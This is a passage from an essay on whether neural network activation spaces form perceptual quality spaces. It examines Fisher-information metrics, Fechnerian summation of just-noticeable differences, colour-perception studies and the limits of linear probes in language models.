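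This matters for the JND test because a network could match human similarity judgements over widely spaced colours and still differ greatly from human vision in how finely it distinguishes similar colours.

Both studies assumed equal, independent noise on every unit, which limits how much we can conclude about the networks themselves. Under this assumption, as with d-prime in the toy network, the formula measures a change to the image by the straight-line distance it produces at the layer, so the result depends on the layer's coordinates. Rescaling some of AlexNet's units could therefore change its principal distortions without changing any of its answers. Rescaling the noise along with the units would prevent this, but that requires the noise to be part of the network. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that neurons in the brain generally don't have equal Gaussian noise, and suggest fitting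 the noise to measurements. They also warn that the method is only certain to be accurate very close to the original image.

### The metric in language models

Language models normally sample their outputs, so the output-sensitivity metric can be defined without assuming added noise. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) studies the final layer, where the model multiplies the activation by a learned list of numbers for each token and turns the results into probabilities with the softmax function. At this layer, G is the covariance matrix of those lists, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities.

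G therefore has few sensitive directions when the model gives almost all its probability to a few tokens. Suppose those tokens are "father" and "uncle". The covariance reflects the difference between those two words but not the difference between "father" and "mother", because "mother" has almost no probability, so a small step towards "mother" has almost no length.

Park and colleagues tested the geometry by steering, which means altering an activation to change what the model does. The usual method adds a fixed direction to the activation, treating steps of equal length as equally large changes whatever their direction. Their method follows the softmax geometry, and they prove that under certain conditions it reaches the target while changing unrelated predictions as little as possible. In an image-matching model, they steered the caption "a photo of one cat" towards "dog". Partway through,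 the usual method made a picture of a cat and a dog together the top match, while their method moved probability directly from cat pictures to dog pictures.

They left the earlier layers to future work. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, computed G at those layers and compared it with a flat metric, one that gives steps of equal Euclidean length the same length in every direction. Three of their measurements need some explanation:

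- The deviation from flat is 0 if G is equally sensitive to all directions. If it were equally sensitive to half of them and ignored the rest, the deviation would be 71 per cent.
- The effective rank is roughly the number of directions that carry most of G's sensitivity. If 20 directions shared it equally, the effective rank would be 20.
- The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest.

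For GPT-2 Small, the deviation was more than 97 per cent at every layer they studied. The other two measurements, as medians over many contexts, were as follows:

| Model | Layer | Condition number | Effective rank | Share of all directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 95 million | 18 | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 71 million | 29 | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 | 50 million | 117 | 15.2% |
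| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 49 million | 131 | 17.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 12,000 | 4.3 | 0.10% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16 | 4,000 | 5.6 | 0.14% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24 | 3,900 | 4.5 | 0.11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 120,000 | 3.2 | 0.08% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 18,000 | 4.5 | 0.11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 | 2,900 | 6.1 | 0.15% |

A condition number of 50 million means that, measured by G, a step in the most sensitive direction is about 7,000 times as long as a step of equal Euclidean length in the least sensitive one. These figures can change with the coordinates used to describe the network, because eigenvalues depend on coordinates. But they show that Euclidean distance, in the coordinates these models actually use, is a very poor guide to the effect on the output.

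The later layers of the 8B models are flatter only in their condition number, which fell about threefold in Llama and fortyfold in Qwen between the earliest and latest layers in the table. A handful of directions still accounted for nearly all the sensitivity. The figures for these models are not comparable with those for GPT-2 Small, because the full matrix was too large to compute and the researchers approximated only its 50 most sensitive directions. They also picked contexts in which the three most likely next tokens were all verb forms and together had at least 70 per cent of the probability. Such concentrated predictions give G few sensitive directions, as Park and colleagues explain, so ordinary text would probably give higher ranks.

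Wang and colleagues also compared steering by G with steering that treated the space as flat. The flat method caused a median of 1.3 times as much unwanted change to the output in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 times as much in Llama and 2.5 times as much in Qwen at the early and middle layers. About three-quarters of the way through the 8B models, the difference was no longer significant. The gains from using G are small next to the condition numbers, partly because an error in a direction that barely affects the output matters little.

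Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, made small changes to activations in 11 language models and compared the measured KL divergence in the output with the predicted value, ½ δhᵀ G δh. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted values had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, so the formula is accurate for small steps in real models. But since G is by definition the second-order effect on the output, this result confirms the calculation more than it supports the choice of G as a quality space.

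The argument that G passes the use test is that every entry of G is derived from how the later layers respond to the activation, even though no step of the network computes G. A researcher's table of JNDs has no such connection to the mechanism.

For each of ten models, including transformers and other designs, Picozzi also measured the distances between the output distributions for the same set of texts. The rankings of these distances had an average correlation of 0.88 between models, against 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations. In another experiment, Picozzi trained several kinds of network on pairs of artificial languages. The output distances changed almost exactly as expected with the language, and hardly at all with the kind of network.

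Output distances largely reflect the language a network learned, so we could doubt that they belong to any particular network. This worry is weaker than the similar one about GPT-4's colour ratings. Those ratings could describe what other people discriminate, whereas output distances describe differences in the network's own predictions. On Rosenthal's account, two perceivers who make all the same discriminations have the same quality space, however they came to make them.

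### Which prompt, and which output?

G varies with the prompt. In the toy network, a step of 0.5 in h1 has length 1 at A but only about 0.2 where the probability of "yes" is 0.99. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, effective ranks ranged from 39 to 152 across the middle half of the contexts. This variation is not a defect in itself, since people's JNDs also vary across a quality space, as they did for the viewer of dark and light grey patches.

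In a transformer, attention also lets the same activation have a different G in different prompts, so the distance between two activations is undefined until the rest of the text is fixed. Picozzi averages G over a set of reference prompts, which is useful for steering, but the average depends on the prompts chosen, just as whitening depends on the sample of inputs.

For a language model, G also usually measures only the effect on the next token, so it barely separates prompts like the two "Paris" ones described earlier, whose continuations differ only later. Zhang calls what the final activation carries about later tokens, once the next token is known, an information surplus. We can include it by using the Fisher information of the whole continuation. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the continuation's Fisher information is the sum of its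 tokens' Fisher information, averaged over the texts the model might produce.

If the toy network gives a second answer after the first, with a "yes" probability of sigmoid(2h2 − 2), this adds 2 × 0.25 × 2 = 1 to the diagonal entry for h2 in G at A. The step from A to C now has length 0.8, while the step from A to B still has length 1. C, previously indistinguishable from A, is now a separate state but still A's nearest neighbour.

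The distance also depends on which differences in the output we count. If we treat "big" and "large" as the same answer, a difference between activations that affects only the choice between those words no longer counts. Merging outputs can shrink distances but never increase them. The general pattern of distances can still remain after heavy merging. Picozzi reduced each model's prediction to the first byte of the text that follows, and models that divide text into different tokens still agreed at 0.91.

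The distance also depends on the sampling temperature. A temperature of 2 halves the length of the step from A to B. If the model always picks the most likely token, the activations fall into regions that share a top token, as Mabrok describes, and the output changes only at the boundaries. G would then be zero inside each region and undefined at the boundaries. Image classifiers usually pick the top class in the same way, so treating their output as a random draw from their probabilities is an assumption about noise, much like adding Gaussian noise to a layer.

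For a network that samples, the output distribution seems the better choice, because it determines what the network can do. The number of samples the reader gets matters little here. It rescales every local length by the same factor, so it changes the size of a JND but not which small steps are longer than others.

### KL divergence is not symmetric

A distance has to be the same in both directions, and KL divergence is not. KL(A ‖ B) is 0.43, but KL(B ‖ A) is 0.33. For very small steps, the two directions agree to second order, so the asymmetry does not affect G. It matters only when we use KL as the distance between states that are far apart.

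There is a symmetric alternative, the Fisher–Rao distance, which is the length of the shortest path between two distributions when Fisher information measures each small step. Zhang gives it in closed form:

d(p, q) = 2 arccos Σ √( p(y) q(y) )

For A and B this is 0.87 in both directions, a little less than the local length of 1, because the network becomes less sensitive on the way from A to B. For A and C it is 0.

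Even if we agree on the distance between states, we still have to decide which states lie between any two of them. Park and colleagues compare two ways of moving between activations at the final layer. At the midpoint of a straight line between the activations for "a black dog" and "a white dog", the model favours pictures of a black-and-white dog, which fit both descriptions. If we instead average the coordinates that correspond to the model's expected output, the midpoint is a mixture, with the probability spread over pictures that fit either description.

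The same thing happens on a small scale in the toy network. Halfway between A and B along the activations, the probability of "yes" is 0.73. It is 0.69 in the average of the two output distributions and 0.71 at the midpoint of the shortest Fisher–Rao path. All three paths put the middle state between A and B, so they give the same order, but each has a different midpoint.

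## Do small discriminable steps add up to the larger differences?

A metric such as G gives the length of a very small step. We can get the distance between two states that are far apart by adding up the lengths of many small steps between them. In 1860, Gustav Fechner proposed measuring the difference between sensations this way, and Rosenthal's count of JNDs is a version of the same idea.

### Fechner's summation

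Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011), in *The Fechnerian Idea*, reconstruct Fechner's method in modern terms. An experimenter plays a tone of intensity x and then a slightly more intense tone y, and records how often the listener judges y to be louder. When the tones are equal, this happens half the time. The proportion rises as y increases, and the steepness of the rise at y = x is the listener's sensitivity there, H(x). The distance between tones a and b is the total sensitivity between them:

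D(a, b) = ∫ₐᵇ H(x) dx

Counting JNDs approximates this integral. Suppose a listener always needs a 10 per cent increase in intensity to notice a difference. Sensitivity is then proportional to 1/x, and the distance is proportional to log(b/a), which is Fechner's logarithmic law. Between intensities of 10 and 20 there are log 2 / log 1.1, or about 7.3, JNDs, but a count gives only seven. Smaller JNDs make the count more accurate, and an experimenter can make them as small as necessary by defining a JND by a success rate closer to chance.

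For colours and other stimuli that vary in several dimensions, Dzhafarov and Colonius (2021), in *Fechnerian Scaling*, add up the dissimilarities along every possible chain of small steps and take the lowest total, or the limit that the totals approach. If the total from a to b differs from the total from b to a, they add the two together, which makes the distance symmetric. When stimuli vary smoothly, the chain becomes a path. With G as the local measure, the length of a path h(t) through activation space is

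L = ∫ √( ḣᵀ G(h) ḣ ) dt

where ḣ is the rate at which the activation changes along the path. The distance is the length of the shortest path.

In the toy network, we can go from A to B in five steps of 0.1 in h1. The steps have lengths of 0.20, 0.19, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.14, which add up to 0.87, the Fisher–Rao distance between A and B. A reader who sees 100 sampled outputs can tell two points apart with 75 per cent accuracy when they are about 0.135 apart, so A and B are about 6.4 just-noticeable differences (JNDs) apart for that reader. Four times as many samples would double the number of JNDs.

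On this definition, the steps along a shortest path always add up to the distance. But the definition doesn't settle whether the total agrees with anything we could measure directly between distant states, or whether finite JNDs behave like the infinitesimal steps in the integral.

### Distances along the curve of natural activations

Rosenthal's chains run through stimuli, so each state along a chain has a stimulus that produces it. But the shortest path under G may cross activations that no input causes. On-manifold distance avoids this problem because it is the length of a path that stays on the surface that natural activations occupy.

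Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, measured such distances in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded its activations at layer 28 and the probability it gave each day of the week, with all other tokens grouped into one extra category. For each answer, they averaged the activations and the output distributions over all the questions that shared it. They then compressed the activations to 64 numbers and fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve, through the averages. The days formed a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. In similar tasks, letters and ages formed open curves.

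The researchers fitted a second curve through the average output distributions, using the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = √( 1 − Σ √( p(y) q(y) ) )

They added up small Euclidean distances along the activation curve and small Hellinger distances along the output curve, and compared the totals for every pair of answers. They also compared the totals along the output curve with straight-line distances between activations. The correlations were as follows:

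| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They summed the output distances between neighbours instead of measuring each distance directly. This matters because a direct distance stops growing once the outputs no longer overlap, whereas summing, which is Fechner's method, can still rank larger differences. Suppose the model gives the right day a probability of 0.8 and each neighbouring day 0.1. The direct Hellinger distance from Monday is then 0.66 to Tuesday, 0.95 to Wednesday and 1, the maximum, to Thursday. If the outputs for letters followed the same pattern, all letters three or more places apart in the alphabet would be equally distant. The summed distances from Monday are 0.66, 1.32 and 1.98.

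Wurgaft and colleagues also tested whether the curve affects behaviour. When they replaced an activation with points along the curve between two days, the model's answer moved smoothly through the days in between. When they used points along a straight line between the two days, the answer jumped between days that are not adjacent. Across the four tasks, outputs along straight lines departed from the model's natural outputs 2.8 times as much on average as those along the curves. They then chose a path through natural outputs and searched for activations that produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path fitted the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24.

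These results are good evidence that the later layers respond to an activation's position along the curve, which bears on the use test. They also suggest that training made the two sets of distances match, because a network's architecture doesn't require them to. An invertible matrix could stretch one side of the weekday loop without changing any answer, so on-manifold distance as Wurgaft and colleagues calculate it fails the redescription test, and the match holds only in the coordinates that Llama learned.

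The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose five points lie in the same order on two curves, with steps of 1, 2, 1 and 2 along one curve and 2, 1, 2 and 1 along the other. Every long step on one curve corresponds to a short step on the other, yet the correlation between the two sets of pairwise distances is 0.875. With 26 points, as in the alphabet, it is about 0.997. The correlation of 0.999 for letters therefore mostly shows that both curves pass through the letters in the same order. A stricter test would compare individual steps, for example by checking whether June is farther from July than July is from August in both the model's activations and its outputs.

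The tasks were also small and had a known order, which the researchers used to fit the curves. Averaging removes any difference between "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday", which both have the answer Wednesday, although the model may discriminate the two questions. No such question has an answer between Monday and Tuesday, so the curve between those points is interpolated.

Two further experiments extend the result beyond single curves and language. In one, the model read long lists of words that followed random walks on a grid or a cylinder, and had to learn from the prompt which words were neighbours. The correlations were 0.99 along the fitted surfaces, and 0.90 and 0.81 for straight lines. The other used a small video model of a car in a valley, where the correlation was 0.99 along the curve and only 0.06 for straight lines. But in the video experiment, the researchers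 calculated the "output" probabilities from the distances between activations and the average activation for each position, so the method itself produced some of the agreement.

### Flat regions and steep boundaries

Equal steps through activation space can have very unequal effects on the output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in". They blended the two activations after the first layer in different proportions and measured how far the final activation moved. It barely moved near either prompt and jumped in between. It moved steadily for similar prompts, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust".

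Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. The jumps became sharper with training and with model size, and networks with random weights hardly showed them. The researchers saw similar results in several model families, but not in Gemma.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found a related pattern in more recent models. They moved activations around a circle that passed through two natural activations and measured how much a block of layers stretched or compressed each part of the circle. Each natural activation lay in a compressed area, with a strongly stretched barrier between them. Artificial activations with similar statistics generally shared one compressed area. Barrier height separated natural pairs from artificial ones almost perfectly (a score of 0.94 to nearly 1, where 0.5 is chance).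 Because they measured stretching by Euclidean distance at a later layer, the exact heights depend on that layer's coordinates.

Unequal steps can still be summed, because the integral gives each part of the path its own sensitivity, but they affect where the JNDs lie. In the toy network, the path from h1 = 0 to h1 = 2 has a length of 2.60. The middle half, where the answer switches from "no" to "yes", accounts for 1.73 of this, or two-thirds of the JNDs.

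Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, explain why learning to sort inputs into categories should produce this pattern. They show that minimising the usual classification error also maximises the information that the last hidden layer carries about the category. In a wide network with slightly noisy activations, the layer should then be most sensitive where the probability of the category changes fastest. For two categories, the relevant measure is

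F(x) = P′(x)² / [ P(x) (1 − P(x)) ]

where P(x) is the probability that input x belongs to the first category and P′(x) is its slope. If P follows the toy network's curve, F is the same as G's entry for h1, which falls from 4 where the categories are equally likely to 0.16 where one has a probability of 0.99. The network therefore stretches the space near the boundary and compresses it inside each category. People show a similar effect, called categorical perception, in which they discriminate better between stimuli near a category boundary than between equally different stimuli within a category.

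F usually peaks near the boundary rather than exactly on it. When one category varies more than the other, the log-odds (the logarithm of P/(1 − P)) change faster on one side of the boundary, which shifts the peak to that side. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal illustrate the theory with artificial categories and handwritten digits. The theory describes optimal learning with overlapping categories, so it predicts a tendency in trained networks but not their exact distances.

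On Rosenthal's account, this stretching is part of the quality space, because the network makes finer discriminations near the boundary. Two networks that learn different categories from the same pictures could therefore have different quality spaces.

### Threshold contours that are not ellipses

If every JND has the same length under G, then in any two dimensions the steps δ of one JND from a given state satisfy δᵀGδ = constant, so they form an ellipse. We can therefore test the metric by measuring the threshold in several directions and checking whether the contour is an ellipse.

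Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, did this with language models. They took activations from layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and rotated them towards a chosen direction without changing their length. They recorded how far the activation moved at the second-to-last layer, and found the angle at which this response crossed a threshold. They used two directions at a time, such as one for wealth and one for gender, and mixtures of the two. To the resulting contour they fitted the curve

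|x/a|ᵖ + |y/b|ᵖ = 1

where x and y are the amounts of the two directions, and a and b are the thresholds for each direction alone. An exponent p of 2 gives an ellipse. Larger exponents make the contour bulge towards a rectangle, which means that a mixture has to go further to have the same effect as either direction alone.

| Kind of direction | Mean exponent | Median exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between prompts that differ in one concept | 2.42 | 2.30 |
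| Feature from a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| Direction chosen for its large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Average difference between randomly paired prompts | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Direction in which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| Random direction | 2.03 | 2.02 |

The exponent for concept directions stayed above 2 in five other models. When the researchers gradually rotated concept directions towards random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. They take this as evidence that later layers suppress mixtures that do not match any one concept, but they say the network may instead be pushing activations back towards the natural surface.

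The contours differ only slightly from ellipses. With an exponent of 2.3, the threshold for an equal mixture of two directions is 2^(1/2 − 1/2.3), or about 1.05, times what G predicts from the thresholds for the two directions. But no choice of G gives this contour exactly, because every quadratic metric gives an ellipse.

G can nevertheless be exactly right for infinitesimal steps. Suppose the response to a step (x, y) is

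R = x² + y² + x⁴ + y⁴

For very small steps the fourth powers are negligible, and the contours are almost circles. An equal mixture has to go 0.5 per cent further than either direction alone to reach a threshold of R = 0.02, and 11 per cent further to reach R = 2. G describes the quadratic part, and the other terms matter only for larger steps, which is why G could predict the effect of Picozzi's small changes almost perfectly even though the contours at a larger threshold are not ellipses.

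Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim set their threshold at half the largest response that both directions could produce, which is probably a much larger change than a JND for a reader who sees many sampled outputs. Halving the threshold left the exponents above 2, but a JND could be much smaller still. We can make JNDs follow G as closely as we like by giving the reader more samples, just as Fechner's count becomes more accurate with smaller JNDs. If we use large JNDs, we need a different local measure. Dzhafarov and Colonius's general theory allows for one, because it lets the sensitivity at a point depend on direction without following an ellipse.

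Human colour thresholds are often treated as ellipses too. In *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space*, Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to adjust a colour in 14 directions from each of 35 reference colours until the difference was clearly noticeable. Three-dimensional ellipsoids fitted the results to within about 10 per cent. This supports a quadratic metric as a good approximation, but a 5 per cent bulge like the one in the language models could easily go undetected in a fit this loose. The differences people set were also about ten times as large as discrimination thresholds.

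### Large colour differences are less than the sum of small ones

In 2022, Roxana Bujack's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that people see a large colour difference as smaller than the sum of the small differences between the two colours, an effect called diminishing returns. No metric like G can produce this effect, because the length of a shortest path is always the sum of the lengths of its parts.

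The 2022 study covered only shades of grey. Stark, Turton and Bujack extended it in *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space* (2025) to a line of colours from green to pink and another from blue to orange. They showed 755 people three colours at a time and asked which of the two outer colours differed more from the middle one. People became less accurate as the differences grew, whereas if differences simply added up, choosing between differences of 30 and 32 units would be as easy as choosing between 10 and 12. The best-fitting scale for perceived difference also flattened out at larger sizes. Allowing for the size of the differences also helped predict judgements of lightness in complex images. In *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments* (2022), a model that did this was right just over 70 per cent of the time, while a model that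 ignored size performed at roughly chance level.

Part of the fall in accuracy could come from noisier judgements of large differences. Stark and colleagues' model assumes that judgements are equally noisy for small and large differences.

Bujack suggested that the usual geometry might still work with a function that shortens long distances. Such a function wouldn't undermine the JND test, because more JNDs would still mean a larger perceived difference. For example, 4, 9 and 16 JNDs might look like differences of 2, 3 and 4. But Stark and colleagues found that a function fitted to one line of colours made worse predictions for the other. Two pairs of colours the same number of JNDs apart could therefore look different by unequal amounts, and a pair more JNDs apart could even look more similar.

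Rosenthal can reply that the number of JNDs is the only measure of difference, so judgements about large differences are a separate matter. Clark can't give this reply as easily, because he also accepts judgements of relative similarity as evidence about the space. The same choice arises for a network, because the direct distance between two output distributions levels off while the sum of the small steps between them keeps growing. Someone who follows Rosenthal should use the sum, and would have no reason to expect a model's ratings of large differences to match it.

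Diminishing returns may leave the order of qualities intact. The dissertation *Diminishing Returns in Color Perception* examined whether diminishing returns change the shortest paths between colours or only the perceived size of the differences, and found only weak evidence that the paths change. In *The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space*, Bujack, Stark and colleagues (2025) define hue, saturation and lightness from perceived differences alone, without assuming that small differences add up. If the paths stay the same, orange is still between red and yellow however we measure the distance from red to yellow.

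## Is the space read out by a probe the network's own?

Researchers can also start from a known order, such as the arrangement of colours in human vision, and search for it in a network's activations. They usually do this with a probe, a small model they train to predict some property from the activations of an already trained network. The simplest kind, a linear probe, predicts the property as w · h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant.

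### Probes as learned distances

A probe can also read distances. The researcher chooses a matrix B and defines

d(h, h′) = ‖B(h − h′)‖

Squaring this gives (h − h′)ᵀBᵀB(h − h′), which has the same form as Mahalanobis distance and the output-sensitivity metric. The matrix in the middle comes from the spread of activations in Mahalanobis distance and from the network's outputs in G, but in a distance probe it comes from target distances that the researcher supplies.

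In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) used distances in parse trees as the probe's target. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links away, although "store" comes right before "was". Hewitt and Manning looked for a single B that would make the squared distances between words' activations match these counts in every sentence, and found one for the language models ELMo and BERT but not for simpler baselines.

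Hewitt explains in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* that squared distances worked much better than plain ones. If three words form a chain with one link between neighbours, the squared distances are 1, 1 and 2, so the plain distances are 1, 1 and 1.41. These rank the pairs correctly but don't add up along the chain, so the middle word is not on the line between the other two.

Suppose people see A and B as identical and C as 2 units from both. In the toy network, a probe with weights (0, 2.5) reproduces these judgements perfectly, because it ignores h1 and multiplies differences in h2 by 2.5. But the network discriminates A from B and never A from C, so the probe has recovered a human space from h2, which the network does not use.

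A good fit is especially easy to get with few stimuli. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, whitening would normally make 93 colours equally distant from one another, and for the same reason a suitable B can put them in any arrangement. A researcher could therefore fit a randomly shuffled version of the human colour space as well as the real one.

### Control tasks

One way to check how much of the success comes from the probe is to give it a meaningless task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read a word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in every sentence. A probe can learn this only by memorising words. They called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

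| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large one can learn almost anything. Hewitt and Liang point out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that lose no information about the input. Since different prompts almost always give a language model different activations, a researcher could in principle read any similarity space from those activations.

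A control task has to test for the shortcut a probe might be using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning would let a model recover the answer. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a high control score always counts against a probe, because activations that identify the word may make even random labels easy to learn.

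### Colour words in language models

Colour is the best-known sensory case. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used a dataset in which 51 people named 330 colour chips. They represented each chip by the average of a language model's activations for the names people gave it. They fitted a linear probe to predict the chip's position in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances approximate perceived differences. For their control task, they shuffled the positions among the chips.

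When the colour words appeared in simple sentences, selectivity, measured here as a share of explained variance, reached 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for a similar model, ELECTRA. But counts of which words occur near each colour word reached 0.70 to 0.72, and fastText, which represents each word with one fixed list of numbers, reached 0.72. Most of the probe's success therefore didn't require a language model. Without a probe, the rank correlation between BERT's similarities and those in CIELAB was only 0.24 at the best layer, compared with 0.23 for fastText.

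The control task was also too easy to beat because it shuffled colours among chips rather than among words. A probe could score well by memorising roughly where "green" and "purple" belong. Only 18 colour words remained after the researchers removed rare ones, and a probe given an arbitrary code for each word, instead of the network's representations, would probably have done nearly as well.

Results for more recent models are similar. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, compared the similarities between colour descriptions in six models with those in CIELAB. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match was between 0 and 0.2, yet probes classified colours with 96.7 per cent accuracy at the layers where the match was best. A probe can therefore classify colours accurately even when the distances between activations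 barely resemble the differences humans perceive.

### Removing what the probe reads

Control tasks test whether the information is in the activations, but not whether later layers use it. One way to test that is to remove the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, deleted the directions it relied on, trained another, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words, and compared this with its performance after deleting the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, its accuracy was about 94 per cent.

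| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Broad parts of speech clearly matter to BERT's predictions. Phrase boundaries are easy to read from its activations, but deleting them did not harm its predictions, perhaps because BERT had finished using them in earlier layers. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing them meant deleting 738 of 768 directions, which ruins almost any prediction. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much deleting the property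 harmed predictions.

In these tests, BERT's input included the word it was predicting, which makes the task unusually easy. When the word was hidden, deleting information about broad parts of speech still lowered accuracy from 57 to 33 per cent, while random deletion lowered it only to 55 per cent.

### Changing what the probe reads

A stricter test is to change the value that the probe reads and see if the network's answer changes to match. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) did this in *Pretty Linear Liars* with people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. They fitted probes to the activations for 8,000 names. For example, they took the activation for someone born in the 1920s and replaced its component along the probe's direction with that of someone born in the 1980s. If the model used that direction, its predicted decade should have moved towards the 1980s.

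With the most accurate probe, the error after the replacement was 13.7, the same as without any intervention. A ridge probe, which unlike the first has a penalty on large weights, was less accurate but lowered the error to 7.1. A direction trained to change the model's answer lowered it to 6.4. The ridge probe's direction was 26 degrees from that trained direction, and the most accurate probe's was 85 degrees from it, almost a right angle.

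The formula for a probe's weights explains this. Along each main direction in which the activations vary, the weight is

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the size of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2 with the target, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001, perhaps by chance. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe relies mostly on a direction that barely varies. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights are 0.49 and 0.01.

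Testing on new examples does not always expose the problem. In Llama it did, because the unpenalised probe's error rose sharply on names it had not been fitted to. But in a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process, the unpenalised probe predicted new examples about ten times better than the penalised one, and changing what the unpenalised probe read had almost no effect.

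The penalty creates a difficulty for the redescription test. If we multiply activations by an invertible matrix D, an unpenalised probe can keep exactly the same distances by replacing B with BD⁻¹, but a penalised probe cannot, because the penalty depends on the units of each number in the activation. So the penalised probes, which worked better in these experiments, depend on the coordinates. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by its effect on the network's answers. That choice draws on evidence about what the network uses, but the probe still depends on the coordinates.

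Probes can read a property accurately from activations that have little effect on a network's answer, and poorly from activations that have a strong effect. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts objects. At its last layers, probes read the count with over 90 per cent accuracy from the parts of the image containing objects, but replacing the activations there did not change the answer. At the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from the same parts, but replacing the activations could change the answer from 1 to 2. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), the direction with the strongest causal effect in one model had only 54 per cent accuracy in identifying which of two tasks the model was doing, while random directions averaged 82.5 per cent.

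Even a probe that finds a useful direction may mix it with others. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a probe for truthfulness into smaller components called features. Only about 12 per cent of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those that most affected the model's true-or-false answers. Deleting these shared features changed 13 to 27 per cent of answers, depending on the number deleted. Deleting features that only the probe relied on changed 6 per cent, and deleting random ones changed 1 per cent.

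### What similarity measures imply about probes

Some similarity measures can also be derived from probes. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) choose an arbitrary target, such as one random number for each stimulus, and fit the best linear probe for it in each of two networks. They measure how well the two probes' predictions agree and average this over many targets. Suitably scaled, the average is linear CKA, a standard way to compare similarity tables, if the probes have a penalty on large weights, and a measure based on canonical correlations if the penalty is on large predictions instead. The second measure doesn't change when either network's activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix.

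Similar tables therefore mean that similar information is available to linear readers. For a single pair of activations, the largest difference in output that a linear reader can have, if its list of weights has length 1, is their Euclidean distance. For A and C, the best weights are (0, 1), which give a difference of 0.8. If we limit the variance of the reader's predictions instead, the largest difference is the Mahalanobis distance. But the toy network's own reader has the weights (4, 0), which give no difference between A and C.

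Harvey and colleagues' average gives every target equal weight, including targets that no part of the network computes. Raw distances therefore reflect what some linear readout could discriminate, which may be far more than the network itself discriminates.

### Is being readable enough?

Someone could argue that this is still a capacity to discriminate. Much of this research assumes, as Harvey and colleagues describe, that the next layer or brain region can easily access anything a linear probe can read. Rosenthal also counts forced guesses and priming as evidence of discrimination, so a discrimination need not show up in every response. If a simple probe can tell A from C, the layer has the information needed to discriminate them.

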